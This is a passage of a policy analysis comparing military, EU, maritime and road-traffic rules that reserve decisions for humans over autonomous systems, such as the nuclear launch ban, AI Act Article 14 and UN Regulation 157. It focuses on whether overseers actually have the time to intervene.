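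Some weapons are exempt from this review. The most important are supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. An operator can override such a system but has little time to do so. The exemption is understandable, since armies have used such defences for decades, but it removes the senior review where the supervisor is least able to make up for a bad design. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had formal authority over the shot but could not tell that the system had misclassified the aircraft.

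The directive also requires a weapon to finish each attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or get the operator's input before continuing. Its controls must be understandable to trained operators and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

If machine learning changes how a weapon operates, the weapon must go through testing again to show that it has kept its safety features and still works as intended. Taken literally, this requirement almost rules out learning during a mission, because nobody can retest a drone in the air. It is stricter than the Geneva draft, which objected only to significant changes. But its effect depends on whether the armed forces notice the change, and if a weapon adjusts itself slightly every hour, there is no obvious time to retest it.

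A unit would violate the directive if it fielded a new weapon without the review or used a modified one without the test. Only the department can enforce the directive, and the secretary of defense can rewrite it.

### The Senate committee's text

A law would be harder to change. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence bill for the 2027 fiscal year, and the Arms Control Association describes what it would require of autonomous weapons. They would have to:

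- allow human operators to supervise them;
- include methods for intervening or ending the operation;
- have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control;
- give controllers adequate monitoring data;
- keep records of the data and logic behind the selection of targets.

The draft would require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". It would also write the directive's review process into law and create a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The committee also wants the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, so the draft is not an attempt to hold it back.

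This is the most concrete American list so far, and an inspector could check most of it by looking at the weapon. Manual control is the hardest item to judge on paper. The pilots of the second Boeing 737 MAX to crash had a manual trim wheel, but they could not turn it at the speed they were flying. A drone operator who suddenly has to take over from software may also have a working control but be unable to use it well.

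Testing could reveal this. The draft would require the Pentagon's office for operational testing to ensure that weapons work as anticipated "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". But the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, so if Congress agreed to both, the office would have to verify more with far fewer staff.

By July 2026 one committee, including its Republican majority, had backed these provisions. The committee's draft becomes law only if the Senate and the House of Representatives pass the same bill and the president signs it. Either chamber can still change or drop the provisions before then.

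### The decision to launch a nuclear weapon

The committee's draft contains one absolute ban, which would prohibit the armed forces from using autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had asked for such a ban in 2023. In the United States, the president makes this decision.

The main international commitment dates from 16 November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The two countries had never said so together before. The statement is not a treaty and sets up no inspections, and neither side could easily check whether the other was keeping to it.

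The decision to use nuclear weapons is the one in this field with the strongest case for staying with humans. Nobody can undo it, an error could kill millions, and no realistic test could show how a learned model would behave in a nuclear war. Hua's argument for removing the human does not apply here, because there is no record of past nuclear exchanges from which a machine could have learned to decide better.

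The weakness of both texts is that they protect only the last step, the human decision. If a learned system analyses satellite data and reports 200 incoming missiles, the president may have ten minutes or less to decide, because an intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive and detection, checks and briefings use up much of that time. The president's decision would comply with the ban even though it is based on the system's output and there is little time to find out whether that output is wrong.

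In 2022 the United States, Britain and France made a broader commitment to keep humans involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear weapons. This covers warnings of an attack as well as orders to use the weapons. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate bill of June 2026 would also ban the use of AI for nuclear targeting, but the committee did not adopt that ban, according to the Arms Control Association.

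### Oversight under the EU AI Act

For civil machines, the most detailed rule is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people who do this must be able to:

1. understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies;
2. remain aware of automation bias;
3. interpret the output correctly;
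4. decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. intervene, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

The deployer, the organisation using the system, must choose a person to decide when to override or stop it. Under Article 26, that person must have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A provider breaks the rules if it sells a system that nobody can effectively oversee, and a deployer breaks them if it assigns oversight to someone without training or authority. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

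The Digital Omnibus postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for systems used for certain listed purposes, including as safety components in road traffic management and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It postponed them until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 14 does not apply directly to cars, aircraft or ships' equipment, which have their own safety laws, and the Act excludes purely military systems. Factory machines will come under the Machinery Regulation instead.

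Article 14 comes closer than most rules to the accounts of meaningful control, because it covers the overseer's understanding of the system as well as the means to stop it. Its reference to a safe state also improves on a plain duty to provide an off switch, since cutting the power to a walking robot would not satisfy it.

The item on automation bias is less convincing, because the doctors who received faulty advice from a chatbot did worse despite their training. A company would protect its operators better by giving them a second source of information, but Article 14 does not explicitly require one.

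Article 14 requires human approval for only one kind of decision. If a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other bodily features, the deployer generally may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Software that runs a gas network may change the pressure without confirmation, as long as the operator can step in.

It is debatable whether the law requires that the person have enough time to react. Article 14 sets no minimum time and no maximum number of machines per supervisor. But it requires oversight to be effective, and a lawyer could reasonably argue that nobody effectively oversees a system that does damage before a person can react. A court might accept this argument. Until one does, a provider can probably satisfy an inspector with a stop button, a manual and a training course.

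### A captain on shore

Maritime law has an older tradition of reserving decisions for one person, the ship's master. Under the main international convention on safety at sea, neither the owner nor anyone else may prevent the master from taking a decision the master considers necessary to save lives or protect the sea. This protects the master's judgement against the company that pays for the voyage more plainly than any rule on autonomous weapons or AI systems protects an operator's.

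The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has been working out how to keep this role when a ship can sail itself. In 2023 its member states agreed on principles for a code on autonomous ships, including that every such ship should have a human master, whatever its level of autonomy. The master need not be on board, but should have the means to intervene when necessary. The IMO plans a voluntary code in 2026 and a binding one that takes effect on 1 January 2032. While the code is voluntary, breaching it has no direct legal consequence unless a country has made it part of its own law.

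"Means to intervene" is a similar promise to the white paper's "at any time", but it is often easier to keep at sea. In a hypothetical case, an autonomous freighter sailing at 20 knots detects a drifting fishing boat 6 nautical miles ahead and must begin its turn while still at least 2 nautical miles away. The master ashore has 12 minutes to notice the alert, look at the radar picture and decide, and even a slow satellite link uses little of that time.

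The margin shrinks in a crowded strait or when one master is responsible for several ships in the same storm. A fire on board is worse, because the person with the authority to fight it may be a thousand miles away with no crew to send. The reviewers of the 100 shipping accidents expected autonomous ships to do worse in this case.

### Ten seconds for the driver

Road law long assumed that each vehicle has a driver who can control it at all times. The UN's convention on road traffic still assumes this, but since 2022 it has treated the requirement for a driver as met while an automated system is driving, if the system complies with the country's technical rules and traffic law.

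UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, sets the minimum time a driver normally has to take over from an automated lane-keeping system. It covers motorway driving, at first up to 60 km/h and now up to 130 km/h, in cars that still need a person in reserve. The car must monitor whether the driver is in the seat, belted and available to take over. When the system reaches its limits, it prompts the driver to take the wheel. If she does not respond, the car begins a manoeuvre to stop safely, but normally not until at least ten seconds after the prompt. At 130 km/h, it covers about 360 metres in that time.

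Ten seconds is not enough time for every driver to take back control. In Eriksson and Stanton's simulator study, some took more than 20 seconds when nothing urgent was happening. But the regulation also requires the car to cope if the driver never responds, which makes it safer than a rule that only gives her the right to take over.

The driver can normally override the system by steering, braking or accelerating, but the regulation allows the car to reduce or suppress her input if that input is about to cause a collision. This exception is similar to the F-16's lockout of roll and yaw.

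The global regulations of June 2026 go further, since they also cover cars in which nobody is ready to drive. Because these cars have no driver for whom the steering could be reserved, the regulations require the manufacturer to demonstrate with a structured body of evidence that the system is safe. National law determines which decisions remain with people. In Germany, for example, a driverless car on public roads needs a "technical supervisor", a named human who can switch the car off and has to approve certain manoeuvres that it proposes. The American companies that answered Senator Markey's questions have remote staff in a similar position, but the case of the school bus in Austin showed that a manoeuvre can be unsafe even when such a person has approved it.

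### Powers without proof

| Rule | Decision reserved | Who holds it | What breaks it | Proof that the person has time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva text, September 2026 | Whether an attack's expected effects are lawful | Those who plan, order or carry out the attack | Nothing yet, as it is not binding | None |
| Directive 3000.09 | Whether to field the weapon; how to use force with it | Senior officials; commanders and operators | Skipping the review, or the test after a learned change | Partial, through realistic tests |
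| Senate committee's text | Intervening, ending the operation, taking manual control | Commanders and operators | Once law, a weapon without these functions | Partial, through realistic tests |
| US–China statement, 2024 | Using nuclear weapons | Each country's leadership | Leaving the decision to a machine, but nobody can check | None |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Disregarding, overriding, stopping | A trained person chosen by the deployer | A system that nobody can effectively oversee | Arguably implied by "effectively" |
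| IMO principles for ships | Decisions on the ship's safety | The master, aboard or ashore | A ship without a master or without means to intervene | None |
| UN Regulation 157 | Taking back the wheel | The driver | For example, a car that gives too little warning | Ten seconds, and the car stops if she does not respond |

Nearly all of these rules guarantee that somebody may intervene, but only the one for motorway driving specifies how long the person has to do so and requires a safe result if they are too slow. California's new 30-second limit covers only how quickly a company must answer calls from emergency services.

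One reason for the pattern is that an inspector can see a stop button and read a training certificate, but a person's time to react is harder to check because it depends on how many machines she is watching and what else is going wrong. A regulator would have to test people at work, including the slow and the tired ones, and repeat the test whenever the company changed its staffing or software. If an inspector had visited Waymo's remote centre at noon on the day of the San Francisco blackout, he would probably have found trained agents keeping up easily with the cars' requests. By six that evening the agents could not keep up, though they still had the same powers.
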